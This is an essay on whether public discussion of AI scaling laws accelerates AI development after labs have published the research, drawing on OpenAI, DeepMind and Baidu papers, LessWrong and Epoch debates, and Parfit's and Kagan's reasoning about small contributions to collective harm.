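# Does outside discussion of AI scaling do harm once the labs have published it themselves?

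## What the labs published about scaling, 2018 to 2022

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts how well an AI model will perform from the resources used to train it. Between 2018 and 2022, two laboratories, OpenAI and Google's DeepMind, published most of the evidence that such formulas hold for language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. Anyone with a large enough budget could use the formulas to estimate roughly how well a model they paid to train would perform.

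People who fear that AI is advancing faster than anyone can make it safe disagreed about what the publications meant for outside discussion. Some concluded that outsiders could now discuss scaling freely because the labs had already made the secret public. Others replied that a published finding changes little until a developer notices, understands and believes it, and that essays, forecasts and news stories make this happen sooner at companies that would otherwise have moved later. How much outsiders could add depends first on what the papers contained and what a competent reader could do with them alone.

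### Parameters, tokens, compute and loss

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token in a text from the tokens before it. A *token* is a word or a fragment of a word; in one of OpenAI's datasets, a word averaged 1.4 tokens. The network's *parameters* are the numbers that training adjusts little by little to improve the predictions. Researchers write N for the number of parameters and D for the number of training tokens.

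*Training compute*, written C, is the number of arithmetic operations in the whole training run, measured in FLOPs (floating-point operations). For the transformer, the network design that nearly all language models use, C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition for every token the model reads. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, adds about four more operations per parameter for each token.

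*Loss* measures how badly a model predicts text. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, averaged over a long stretch of text. A loss of 2 means that the model's uncertainty is, on average, about the same as if it were choosing among seven equally likely tokens.

### The growth of compute

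In May 2018 Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, both then at OpenAI, published the lab's *AI and compute*, a short analysis of how much compute had gone into well-known AI systems. They estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, growing more than 300,000-fold. Moore's law, the rule of thumb that chip capacity doubles about every two years, would have produced a sevenfold rise over the same period. The first version of the post gave 3.5 months, a figure preserved in AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results*.

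The chart behind the figure, OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, runs from a 2012 image classifier to DeepMind's Go-playing program of 2017. Amodei and Hernandez reconstructed most of the numbers from details in the original papers. If a paper described the network fully, they counted the operations for one training example and multiplied by the number of examples and the number of passes through them. Otherwise, they multiplied the number of chips by their rated speed, the training time, and a guess at the fraction of that speed the run used, usually a third.

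Both methods work for AlexNet, an image classifier. The estimate based on running two graphics cards for five to six days is 0.0058 petaflop/s-days, and the estimate based on 90 passes through 1.2 million images is 0.0054. (A petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.) OpenAI aimed only to be right within a factor of two or three, an error that hardly matters beside a 300,000-fold rise.

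The post attributed part of the rise to better chips, but most of it to researchers finding ways to use more chips at once and being willing to pay for them. OpenAI thought the hardware for the biggest runs cost single-digit millions of dollars, at a time when the world spent about a trillion dollars a year on hardware. Any rival, investor or official could compare those two numbers and see how much further the trend might run. Within two months, Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, was working out how long growth at that pace could last. Growth has since slowed. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* puts the overall growth of training compute at about fourfold a year, compared with roughly tenfold in the 2018 post.

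All of this concerned inputs. The post had one sentence about results, to the effect that more compute seemed to lead predictably to better performance. It gave no curve from which a reader could quantify the improvement.

### The power laws of 2020

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI (2020) reported that a language model's loss followed a power law in model size, dataset size and training compute. Under a power law, multiplying the input by a given factor always reduces the loss by the same percentage, however large the input already is. The team trained models of between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. Researchers at Baidu had reported related patterns in 2017, but the OpenAI team covered a far wider range for transformers and drew practical advice from the results.

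| Input in short supply | Fitted law for the loss L | Effect of ten times more |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters, N | (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076 | loss falls 16% |
| Training tokens, D | (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095 | loss falls 20% |
| Compute, C, in petaflop/s-days | (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050 | loss falls 11% |

Each law assumes that the other inputs are plentiful, and the one for compute also assumes that the developer divides the budget optimally between a bigger model and more data. The exponents are small, so the returns diminish. The regularity of the results impressed readers, since the compute trend held over eight orders of magnitude. The network's shape also had little effect on the loss, even when Kaplan and colleagues changed the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40, so a follower did not need to discover a special architecture first.

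"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" recommended putting most of any increase in compute into a larger model, and concluded that "big models may be more important than big data." The best model size grew as compute to the power of 0.73, so a developer with ten times the compute should make the model more than five times larger and not quite double the data. Large models learned more from each token, and it was more efficient to stop training them early, with the loss still about 10% above where it would finally settle. By the paper's estimate, this reached a given loss with 65% less compute than the usual practice of training a smaller model until its loss had almost stopped falling.

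A laboratory could now cheaply train a few small models, fit a line through their losses, and estimate the loss of a run a thousand times larger before paying for it. OpenAI applied the scaling analysis at large scale within months. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, cites that analysis as the reason for training much larger models on far fewer tokens than was typical. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Its results extended the compute trend by two more orders of magnitude with at most a slight departure from the line, and the lower loss came with better scores on a broad range of language tasks.

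In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) fitted the kind of curve already found for language to images, video, paired images and text, and mathematical problems. They added a constant for the part of the loss that no model can remove because the data are partly unpredictable. The best model size for a compute budget C grew as roughly C^0.7 in every domain. Larger models did better on mathematical problems harder than those in training, but only to the extent that they did better on problems like those in training, so size itself brought no extra ability to handle harder ones.

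In their 2020 paper, Kaplan and colleagues said they had no theory of why the scaling laws held. They also reported that their equations contradicted each other when extended to around a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, give or take a factor of ten. They expected the laws to fail by that point at the latest.

### Chinchilla and its correction

The advice about size failed sooner. In March 2022 Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, reported DeepMind's own survey of more than 400 models, most of them larger than OpenAI's. Their formula for the loss is

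L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the loss added by the model's finite size, and the third is the loss added by finite data. The published constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

Because the two penalties shrink at similar rates, reducing them together takes the least compute to lower their sum. DeepMind estimated the best split between model size and data by three methods, the third of which was fitting this formula. Under all three, size and data should grow at nearly the same rate. With ten times the compute, a developer should make both about 3.2 times larger. By that standard, the leading models at the time were far too big for the amount of data they were trained on.

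DeepMind tested the claim at full scale by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took about the same compute as its earlier model Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. On MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. A panel of forecasters had expected the best model to reach only 63.4% by June 2023. Chinchilla also did better on all but four of 62 tasks from BIG-bench, another collection of tests. Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledged that they had only two large runs to compare, and a few details of the training differed besides size and data. Still, Chinchilla outperformed a model four times its size on nearly every task, and it was cheaper to run.

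Of all these papers, "Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" came closest to a set of instructions. It included a table of the compute and number of tokens needed for each model size. The table listed 205 billion tokens and 1/46 of Gopher's training compute for a model of 10 billion parameters, and 21 trillion tokens and 221 times Gopher's compute for a model of a trillion parameters. The paper described its methods as easy to reproduce.

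One part did not reproduce. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, wanted to check the third method but did not have DeepMind's measurements, so they recovered 240 data points from a figure in the paper, reading each model's loss from the colour of its dot. The published formula fitted those points badly. It also implied about 70 tokens per parameter, when DeepMind had trained Chinchilla on 20. The team found two causes, one of which the original authors confirmed: their fitting program had stopped before it reached the best answer. The other was rounding, since cutting β from 0.2849 to 0.28 is enough to distort the predictions noticeably. The corrected formula is

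L = 1.817 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366

and it agrees with DeepMind's other two methods at about 20 tokens per parameter. The main recommendation of 2022 therefore stood, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirmed it again after deliberately disturbing the analysis in various ways. But for two years anyone who relied on the formula itself was using the wrong constants, and the people who put it right worked outside the lab, with only the published paper to go on.

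### GPT-3's budget, spent differently

A reader could use the 2022 result to choose a model's size for a given amount of compute. GPT-3's training compute was 6 × 175 billion parameters × 300 billion tokens, or about 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP. If a developer with the same compute wants 20 tokens per parameter, then D = 20N, the rule C = 6ND becomes C = 120N², and N is the square root of 3.15 × 10²³ / 120. The model would have about 51 billion parameters and train on a little over 1 trillion tokens.

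Putting the numbers into the corrected formula gives the following losses, with DeepMind's pair of models for comparison.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Penalty for size | Penalty for data | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 0.059 | 0.132 | 2.01 |
| Same budget, respent | 51 billion | 1.02 trillion | 0.091 | 0.084 | 1.99 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.00 |
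| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.97 |

Too little data raised the loss of GPT-3 and Gopher far more than too few parameters did. The gap between Gopher and Chinchilla in the last column is only 0.03, but Chinchilla scored more than seven points higher on MMLU. On these figures, a developer could have matched GPT-3's loss with about three-fifths of its compute and a model less than a third as large, which would also have been cheaper to run. This is a rough estimate of the saving, because the constants come from DeepMind's training text and OpenAI trained GPT-3 on different data.

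Until 2022, then, the best-known public advice led developers into an expensive mistake. Gopher, Jurassic-1 (from the Israeli company AI21) and the 530-billion-parameter MT-NLG (from Microsoft and Nvidia) were all trained on roughly as many tokens as GPT-3, whatever their size. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, write of "vast amounts of compute" going to waste. They trace most of the error to two choices in the 2020 study, which left out the parameters that encode the vocabulary and relied on small models, where those parameters are a large share of the total. When they imposed the same choices on simulated data from the Chinchilla formula, the exponent rose from about 0.5 to between 0.74 and 0.78, close to the 0.73 of 2020. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced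 the 2020 law and attributed the error to somewhat different causes: the compute used by the network's last layer, the length of the warm-up at the start of training, and settings not adjusted for model size. Both groups ended up agreeing with DeepMind. The episode makes it harder to judge how publication affects the pace of AI, because the 2020 paper encouraged developers to build large models but also led them to build those models inefficiently.

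Scaling practice has since changed. The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter minimises only the compute used in training, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that developers now deliberately go far beyond it to get small models that are cheap to run. Scaling has also spread to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from feedback on its own attempts, and to the compute a model uses while answering. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* reported steady gains from both. These newer curves are less dependable. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits an S-shaped curve that levels off, instead of a power law. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), forecasts are highly reliable only up to about twice the compute already used, and are less reliable for coding than for mathematics.

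### What the papers left out

A reader who had mastered every formula above would still have been some way from a working model, and further from a reason to build one. The papers of 2018 to 2022 left out most of the following:

- The engineering. The formulas give the right size for a model but do not explain how to keep a very large number of chips working on it together. The GPT-3 paper deals with its hardware and its way of splitting the work in a few sentences. At a workshop that led to *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), one participant compared such projects to particle accelerator experiments, because they need many teams with different skills.
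- The data. OpenAI explained how it had collected its 2020 dataset, from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and others had approved of, and this was exact enough for outsiders to imitate. For GPT-3 it named two collections of books only as Books1 and Books2. DeepMind published the proportions of its mixture and kept the text.
- The code that trained the models, and in DeepMind's case the measurements behind the fit, which is why Besiroglu and his colleagues had to work from the colours in a chart.
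- Any argument about general intelligence. Kaplan and colleagues left open even whether a lower loss would keep bringing better performance on useful language tasks, though they suspected that smooth curves might hide abrupt changes in ability. The 2018 post went furthest, with its advice to prepare for systems far beyond those of the day. The claim that making simple networks much larger would be enough, or nearly enough, to produce general intelligence is the scaling hypothesis, and a reader who wanted the case for it had to look elsewhere.

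## The argument that outside discussion adds little

Part of that case appeared on LessWrong, a discussion site popular with people who worry about AI. In *Are we in an AI overhang?*, posted there in July 2020, Andy Jones argued that the largest technology companies could already afford far bigger models than GPT-3. Jones used *overhang* to mean a period in which people could build transformative AI (AI that changes society as much as the industrial revolution did) but do not, because nobody has realised that it is possible. Once somebody does, progress is sudden. Jones feared that such a period had begun, and that GPT-3 would prompt Google, Facebook and similar companies to start projects a hundred times larger within months.

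Writing publicly about AI scaling carried a risk, because executives at the labs could read it too. Commenters on LessWrong raised this problem in 2020, and a commenter raised it again in 2022 with the founders of Epoch, a research organisation now called Epoch AI. Both times, someone who had to decide what to publish or promote explained why open discussion was acceptable.

### Two defences of open discussion

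The LessWrong user habryka promoted Jones's post to the site's curated selection, after some hesitation. Spreading the idea of an overhang might encourage AI companies to scale up drastically without concern for safety. After talking to other people, habryka concluded that the post added little risk of that kind. Jones then asked what had settled the question of whether it was an information hazard, a risk that arises from spreading true information. habryka gave a mixture of reasons:

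- The view was already reasonably common among people in machine learning, so making it slightly less common would change little. A good write-up could turn it into common knowledge, where people also know that others know it, and this would help them coordinate.
- Jones had put more stress on safety than most people who write about the subject, and habryka expected the next post, the one that would fill the gap, to put less.
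- Curation mostly sends a post to people who care about safety. This one had also spread already, on the technology forum Hacker News and elsewhere. (Slashdot, a technology news site, carried Jones's opening paragraphs on 28 July.) Holding it back would mainly have hindered the people most worried about the problem.

Epoch faced the question within two days of its launch. *Announcing Epoch* (Sevilla, Villalobos and colleagues, 2022) introduced a group that would gather data on trends in machine learning and forecast when transformative AI might arrive. The group had already released a dataset covering the training compute of more than 100 models, and *The Economist* had featured the work. On 29 June 2022, a commenter called ofer asked how Epoch chose its projects and decided how to communicate them. ofer wrote that getting many people excited about scaling could be counterproductive, and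 the magazine had used the title "The blessings of scale".

Jaime Sevilla replied the same day that people in AI safety had become too reluctant to discuss such matters. Sevilla argued that talk of scaling was "unlikely to goad major companies to invest much more in AI", because their incentives were already huge, and that people working on safety would benefit from the best guesses of those who had spent longest on the subject.

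Even so, any member of Epoch's staff could object to a planned paper or post. If the staff agreed that the harm outweighed the benefit, Epoch did not publish it. If they could not agree, they asked trusted partners for advice. Epoch shared some unpublished work privately with selected readers. Another commenter, Zach Stein-Perlman, asked how often this process had made a difference. On 1 July Sevilla recalled three in-depth conversations about particular pieces, none of which had led to a substantive change. But Sevilla could think of at least three other cases in which Epoch had decided against a project or edited information out of an article, on grounds such as "we may not want to call attention about this topic."

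The grounds concern attention, which a writer can draw even to facts that anybody could look up. Sevilla's position was therefore narrower than the claim that published facts are harmless to repeat. Epoch thought general discussion of scaling was safe because the companies already had a motive to scale, but that particular topics could still call for silence.

### What has to be true

The argument is that outside discussion adds little because the labs have already published papers giving the curves, the recommended model sizes and the results. Any company that can spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run employs people whose job includes reading such papers, and it competes in a market where a better model could be worth billions. Those employees would learn nothing new from an essay that restates the papers, and the essay would add little to the company's already strong motive.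 Safety researchers, officials and the public are less likely to have read the papers, so they are the ones who would lose if outsiders kept quiet, and the silence would delay almost no one.

Three separate claims support this conclusion:

- The people able to act have read the papers.
- They already have reason enough to act.
- The commentary contains nothing new.

habryka leaned on the claim about reading and Sevilla on the claim about motive. Neither said that commentary contains nothing new, and habryka's defence partly depended on its doing something that the papers had not done.

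Of these assumptions, the easiest to grant is that researchers have read the published work, but it is harder to grant that the people who approve budgets have. A view can be common among machine-learning engineers and rare among the executives they report to. Jones thought the executives were the obstacle, and that they had only to stop treating language processing as "cutesy blue-sky research" and start counting the quarters until it made a profit. In the same discussion, the essayist Gwern attributed the rivals' inaction to disbelief in the scaling hypothesis, which is different from not knowing the evidence.

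That comment started a short argument about motive. One reader doubted that it should get much attention, since it was "essentially a persuasive essay for why other groups should compete" with OpenAI. Another replied that any technology executive would wonder why a competitor had a capability their own company lacked. A further reply was that having a thought is poor evidence that an organisation will change course. For fifteen years, anybody in the car industry could have thought that electric cars were the future, but the traditional manufacturers had still been slow to switch.

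Jones's own experience fits the car-makers' example. Nine months later, Jones called the post "shrill" and said that events had fallen well short of its fears. Jones now thought a project a hundred times the size of GPT-3 was very unlikely within 18 months of the post. Jones still believed that companies could run AI projects on vastly larger budgets, but convincing the people who held those budgets was "apparently much harder than I thought". Jones had also mistaken an extreme personal reaction to GPT-3 for a typical one, and knew of nobody else who had dropped everything to move into AI safety because of it.

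If a huge incentive and a public set of results did not quickly lead developers to raise their budgets, then Sevilla's "huge incentives" were not enough by themselves in 2020, and there were developers left to persuade. But a widely read essay making the financial case did not visibly raise budgets either. Commentary may still add little, even though one premise of that argument was wrong, because an outsider's post may be a weak means of persuasion. Nine months without a giant model is limited evidence for that, though, since a company can decide to build one long before anybody outside hears of it.

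As for novelty, Jones worked entirely from public figures. GPT-3 had cost an estimated $5 million in compute and perhaps $10 million in labour. Google, Amazon and Microsoft each spent about $20 billion a year on research and development and as much again on capital projects. Jones rounded their combined spending to $100 billion, of which a model a hundred times larger, at a billion dollars or more, would take about 1%. Jones also calculated that computing on the chips assumed in the $5 million estimate cost about $1,000 per petaflop/s-day, and that cheaper consumer cards set a floor nearer $25. OpenAI had made a similar comparison in 2018, between the price of the biggest runs and the world's spending on hardware. Jones instead compared the cost of one working model with the budgets of three named companies, which an executive at any of them could check in a minute.

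habryka's first reason has a further difficulty. If a clear write-up can turn a scattered belief into common knowledge among cautious people, it can do the same inside a company, where an engineer who wants a bigger budget can forward it to a manager. The benefit and the harm both come from making the idea easier to share, so habryka's defence depends on who reads the write-up. The defence is plausible for a curated selection that goes mainly to people worried about safety, and less so for a post on the front page of Hacker News.

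### Working out an expected speed-up

These disagreements are easier to handle with a rough calculation. For a single piece of writing and a single developer,

expected speed-up = r × u × a × m

where r is the chance that the piece reaches someone with influence over the developer's decisions; u is the chance that a developer it reaches was not already convinced; a is the chance that such a developer then acts because of the piece; and m is the number of months by which it acts sooner than it otherwise would have. To find the effect on AI as a whole, multiply by a weight w, the number of months by which the field advances when that developer gains one month, and add up the results for all developers.

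Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that r is 0.3, u is 0.5, a is 0.1 and m is 6 months. Then

0.3 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 6 months = 0.09 months, or about 3 days.

Nobody would ever observe a delay or an advance of three days, because that figure is an average. With these numbers, the piece has no effect 98.5% of the time and brings a developer's decision forward by half a year the other 1.5%. A writer who pictures the typical result will therefore expect no effect, and will nearly always be right.

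Each claim in the counterfactual argument lowers one or two of the factors. u is small if the people able to act have read and believed the papers, m is small if competition would soon have pushed them to act anyway, and a is small if the commentary contains nothing new. habryka's remark about the next post also affects m, because if another writer would soon have published a similar post, the first can bring a decision forward only by the time between the two. If the second post would have persuaded the same company two weeks later, m falls from six months to half a month, and the expected speed-up falls from three days to five and a half hours.

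The next table changes one factor at a time and leaves the others at their starting values. The ranges are invented too.

| Factor | Starting value | Low value | Result | High value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the developer, r | 0.3 | 0.1 | 22 hours | 0.9 | 8 days |
| Not already convinced, u | 0.5 | 0.05 | 7 hours | 0.9 | 5 days |
| Acts because of the piece, a | 0.1 | 0.001 | 40 minutes | 0.3 | 8 days |
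| Months gained, m | 6 | 0.25 | 3 hours | 24 | 11 days |

Because the factors are multiplied, doubling any one of them doubles the result, but some of the starting guesses could be much further off than others. The chance of reaching a developer cannot rise above 1, a little over three times the starting value, and the chance that the developer is unconvinced (u) can at most double. The chance that a company acts on an outsider's essay (a) could easily be a hundred times smaller than the starting guess of one in ten, and the months gained (m) could be a few days or a couple of years. Most of the uncertainty is therefore in a and m, and no list of what the labs have published can settle either of them. Such a list does help in estimating u. Once a company has committed its budget, u is zero for that decision, and so is the whole result.

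The factors are also linked. Companies whose engineers read LessWrong probably already take scaling seriously, while an unconvinced executive is less likely to see the post or to respect it. If half of all developers are unconvinced and a post reaches only developers in the other half, its effect is zero, although multiplying the two averages would give 0.15. The definition of u therefore covers only developers that the piece reaches, and the counterfactual argument is stronger for a specialist forum than for a magazine that many managers read.

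Adding up over several developers shows where the risk is concentrated. Here are three imaginary ones.

| Invented developer | r | u | a | m | w | Effect on the field |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader, committed to scaling | 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.1 | 6 | 0.6 | 5 hours |
| Large company, undecided | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 6 | 0.3 | 20 hours |
| Small start-up | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 6 | 0.02 | 7 hours |

The post is three times as likely to reach the leader as the large undecided company, and a month gained by the leader moves the field twice as far. The undecided company still accounts for more than 60% of the total effect, because only it has both a large budget and a decision left to make. Sevilla's remark was about "major companies" in general, but the answer may well differ between those that have decided and those that have not.

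### When every writer can say the same

On these invented numbers, a single post loses the world about a day. Its author may reasonably conclude that the effect is too small to worry about. But if a thousand people reason this way and publish, together they may persuade a large company a year early. Moral philosophers have studied what goes wrong in this reasoning, where a thousand contributions that each seem negligible add up to a year.

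Giving each of a thousand writers a thousandth of the blame fails for a reason Parfit (1984) explains in *Reasons and Persons*. In his example, a hundred miners are trapped, and four people standing on a platform are enough to raise the lift that saves them. You could join them as a fifth, or go elsewhere and save ten other people on your own. If credit is divided equally, joining earns you twenty lives, which is more than ten, so you should join, and the ten other people die needlessly. Parfit instead compares what happens if you act with what happens if you don't. The counterfactual argument uses the same method, which favours habryka and Sevilla over anyone who would blame a writer merely for being one of many.

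Parfit also criticises people who apply the method and then round small numbers down to zero. Nuclear engineers who ignored any risk of one in a million or less would ignore a component with a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe on any given day. If many reactors each had many such components, a catastrophe would come fairly soon. A tiny chance should be given its full weight when the stakes are very high or when people will run the risk very many times. A 1.5% chance of moving a major developer by six months arguably meets both conditions.

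The same goes for tiny effects. In another of Parfit's cases, a thousand people each pour a pint of water into a cart, which carries it to a thousand wounded men in a desert. Each pint gives each man only a thousandth of a pint, too little for him to notice, but all the pints together relieve his thirst. An essay may work this way when it makes an idea a little more respectable without changing anyone's mind.

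Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, separates that kind of case from another, in which most acts do nothing and one sets off a large effect. His example is buying a chicken. Suppose that a butcher orders a new crate of 25 birds each time customers have bought 25. A shopper who does not know the day's total has a 1 in 25 chance of causing the butcher to order another 25 birds, so the expected harm is the suffering of one chicken. The expected harm would be the same with crates of 50 or 144, because a larger crate reduces the chance by the same factor that it increases the harm. Kagan points out that the shopper's place in the queue does not matter. If 67 people each buy a chicken in a day, the butcher orders two crates, and the fiftieth customer could not have prevented the second order by staying at home, because someone else would have become the fiftieth.

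Most decisions to train a large model are of this triggering kind, because a board either approves a budget or does not. Essays may make scaling respectable gradually, but the board eventually votes, and a writer's effect depends on the chance that their essay changed the result. If a thousand essays together bring one company's decision forward by twelve months, and no writer can tell which of them matter, then Kagan's reasoning gives each an expected effect of a thousandth of twelve months, or about nine hours. Each effect is small, but together they add up to the full twelve months.

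Kagan allows one exception, which is the best philosophical support for the claim that the secret is already out. If a reliable informant tells you that 66 other people will buy chickens today, no extra crate depends on your purchase, and its expected harm is nil. Parfit makes a similar point with the water-cart. Once it is full, a latecomer who adds a pint only makes a pint overflow and so has no reason to add it, although the people who poured earlier had good reason. Each person's reasons depend on what they had reason to believe at the time. A writer who can see that a company has already ordered the chips is in the latecomer's position, but a writer in July 2020 who saw Google's apparent lack of interest was not.

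In 1984 Parfit thought that an act's expected effects did not always settle whether it was wrong. Suppose two men shoot a third at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Neither man makes a difference, given what the other does, so Parfit held that an act could be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm. His draft paper *What We Together Do* (1988) begins by withdrawing this point: "I now believe that the mistake was mine." He argued that individuals make decisions and groups do not, and that an individual should do whatever has the best expected result on the evidence available. In his example, ten miners are together in one of two flooded shafts, and each shaft is equally likely. Closing one gate saves all ten if they are in the first shaft and none if they are in the second, closing a second gate does the reverse, and closing a third saves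 nine wherever they are. You should close the third, though it is certain not to be the best choice in hindsight. By the same standard, publishing a post could have been a mistake even if it changed nothing, or a reasonable risk even if it did some harm.

Some philosophers doubt that expected value can always be calculated. Nobody can say which essay makes an idea respectable, and there may be no such essay. Julia Nefsky raises a related worry, that there may be no precise fact about whether the outcome of a given act is harmful. Howard Nye, writing about people's duty to limit the damage they do to the environment, concludes that the expected-value approach can deal with this worry. The more practical problem for a writer on scaling is that their chance of making a difference depends heavily on how many other people are writing.

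### One post and a thousand

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each post independently has a 0.5% chance of convincing a particular company, and that being convinced saves the company six months. With n posts, the chance that at least one convinces the company is 1 − 0.995ⁿ.

| What somebody could withhold | Other posts in circulation | Fall in the chance of convincing the company | Expected delay |
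|---|---|---|---|
| One post | None | 0.5 percentage points | 22 hours |
| One post | 999 | 0.003 percentage points | 9 minutes |
| All 1,000 posts | None | 99.3 percentage points | 6 months |
| 300 posts | 700 | 2.3 percentage points | 4 days |
| 300 posts | 50 | 61 percentage points | 3.6 months |

Nine minutes is a fair estimate of one author's effect when many others are writing. A thousand such effects add up to only six days, yet the whole genre moved the company by six months. The separate effects do not add up to the total because each post's effect is small only when the others exist. An author can therefore be right that their own post changes almost nothing, even if a critic is right that the posts together changed a great deal. Kagan arrived at equal shares of nine hours by assuming that the writer knows nothing about where the total stands, but a writer who knows that a thousand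 others are saying the same thing does know something about it.

Repetition can also make posts more influential. If a manager dismisses an idea the first nine times and takes it seriously the tenth, the posts reinforce one another, and a post that arrives near the tipping point has a larger effect than average. The 0.5% figure would then rise as the genre grew, at least for a while, and one author among many could no longer rely on the nine-minute figure.

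The relevant row of the table depends on how much a decision controls. Jones controlled one post. A single decision about Epoch's publication policy covered a stream of papers, datasets and articles. A rule about what LessWrong promotes covers even more, and so does a custom that a whole community keeps. Someone who could persuade many others to hold back faces the larger question. Parfit said in 1984 that such a person ought to ask it, because doing the best one can alone is not enough for someone who could have persuaded a group to do better.

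Even a community has limited power, because people worried about AI can silence only themselves, and journalists, investors and enthusiasts will go on writing. In the last two rows of the table, withholding 300 posts causes a delay of four days when 700 others remain, and of more than three and a half months when only 50 remain. Restraint is therefore most useful while a subject is obscure and cautious people do most of the writing about it, and it has very little value once the subject is popular.

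A defender of open discussion has to discount the benefits as well as the harms. If a post's harm shrinks to nine minutes because a thousand others say the same thing, its help to safety researchers and officials shrinks for the same reason. The exception is a post that is better than whatever would have replaced it. According to habryka, Jones's post was such an exception because the next one would have said less about safety.

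## Why published results did not convince other labs

habryka assumed that people in machine learning already knew about scaling, and Sevilla assumed that the big companies already had reason enough to act on it. Baidu, the Chinese search company, offers a test of both assumptions. It published scaling curves of its own more than two years before OpenAI's, and it had the money to use them.

### Baidu's curves

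Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, measured how a model's errors fall as its training data grow. They took leading models in four fields, shuffled the training data and cut them into portions, each roughly twice the size of the one before. For each portion they searched for the size of model that did best on examples it had not seen. The experiments took about 50 years of graphics-chip time. In every field the error followed the same kind of formula,

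ε = α · m^β

where m is the amount of training data, α is a constant for the problem, and β is a negative exponent that sets how steeply the error falls. The last two columns below follow from the exponents, on the assumption that the power law continues.

| Task | Exponent β | Effect of ten times the data | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying images | −0.309 | error falls 51% | 9 times as much |
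| Recognising speech | −0.299 | error falls 50% | 10 times as much |
| Translating German to English | −0.128 | error falls 26% | 220 times as much |
| Predicting the next character | −0.094 | loss falls 19% | 1,600 times as much |
| Predicting the next word | −0.066 | loss falls 14% | 36,000 times as much |

Theorists had expected exponents of −0.5 or −1, but real systems learned far more slowly. Better designs lowered the whole curve without making it steeper, and two quite different networks for predicting words had almost the same exponent. The best model size was also predictable. For most of the word models, ten times the data needed about five times as many parameters.

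A company could have used the curves to decide whether more data were worth collecting and to estimate how much computing a given accuracy would take, as Hestness and colleagues proposed. They wrote that the results "underscore the importance of continued computational scaling." They lacked OpenAI's later curve for compute itself and its advice on dividing a budget between model size and data, and they worked with older network designs. But anyone looking for evidence that bigger models and more data bring predictable gains could find it in this paper.

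Baidu publicized the finding. In an announcement reprinted on a website for investors, Baidu Research said it hoped to "spark a broader conversation" about speeding up progress. In March, *Deep learning scaling is predictable, empirically* (2018), a blog summary with the same title as the paper, said the results might affect some companies' strategies. That September, Hestness (2018) presented the finding at an industry conference in San Francisco, in a talk called *Your deep learning applications want scale*. *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy* (2019) then used the curves to project how much data and how large a model each field would need to reach a target accuracy.

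People noticed the paper, and a few built on it, but no company is known to have invested heavily in a giant language model because of it. By Gwern's count, GPT-3 was still the only model of its kind with more than 17 billion parameters in late October 2020, nearly three years after the paper came out. Baidu had known about the scaling curves longer than anyone, but it had not announced a model close to that size.

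Other labs may not have believed the results, but the bottom row of the table suggests another explanation. Baidu's biggest word-prediction experiments used about 400 million words. Halving the loss from there would have taken more than 10 trillion, several times what DeepMind later used for Chinchilla. *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy* likewise found that language would need the most data of any field. A manager could accept every number and conclude that language was the worst place to spend money on scale. Hestness and colleagues pointed to the immense gains possible if somebody found a way to make the curve steeper, which is a reason to fund research into new methods. They did not explain in the paper why a 14% fall in loss might be worth ten times the data.

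One person who did act on such curves, Dario Amodei, had seen them in his own work. Hestness and colleagues cite a 2016 speech-recognition paper, with Amodei as first author, that found a power law in the amount of training data. Amodei later co-wrote OpenAI's 2018 post on compute and led the GPT-3 project.

### Gwern's explanation

In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), an essay on GPT-3, Gwern tried to show why small reductions in loss matter. A model learning to predict text first picks up which letters are common, then spelling, then which words tend to appear together. Each stage lowers the loss by less than the one before. By the time the model is learning to match pronouns to names, always choosing correctly between "he" and "she" instead of guessing at random lowers the loss by less than 0.02 bits per character, though no human reader would miss a wrong pronoun. Gwern put human performance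 at about 0.7 bits per character and argued that the gap between a good model and a person consists mostly of rare, hard cases like this, which depend on reasoning or knowledge of the world. If that is right, a model can gain a lot of ability while its loss curve looks almost flat.

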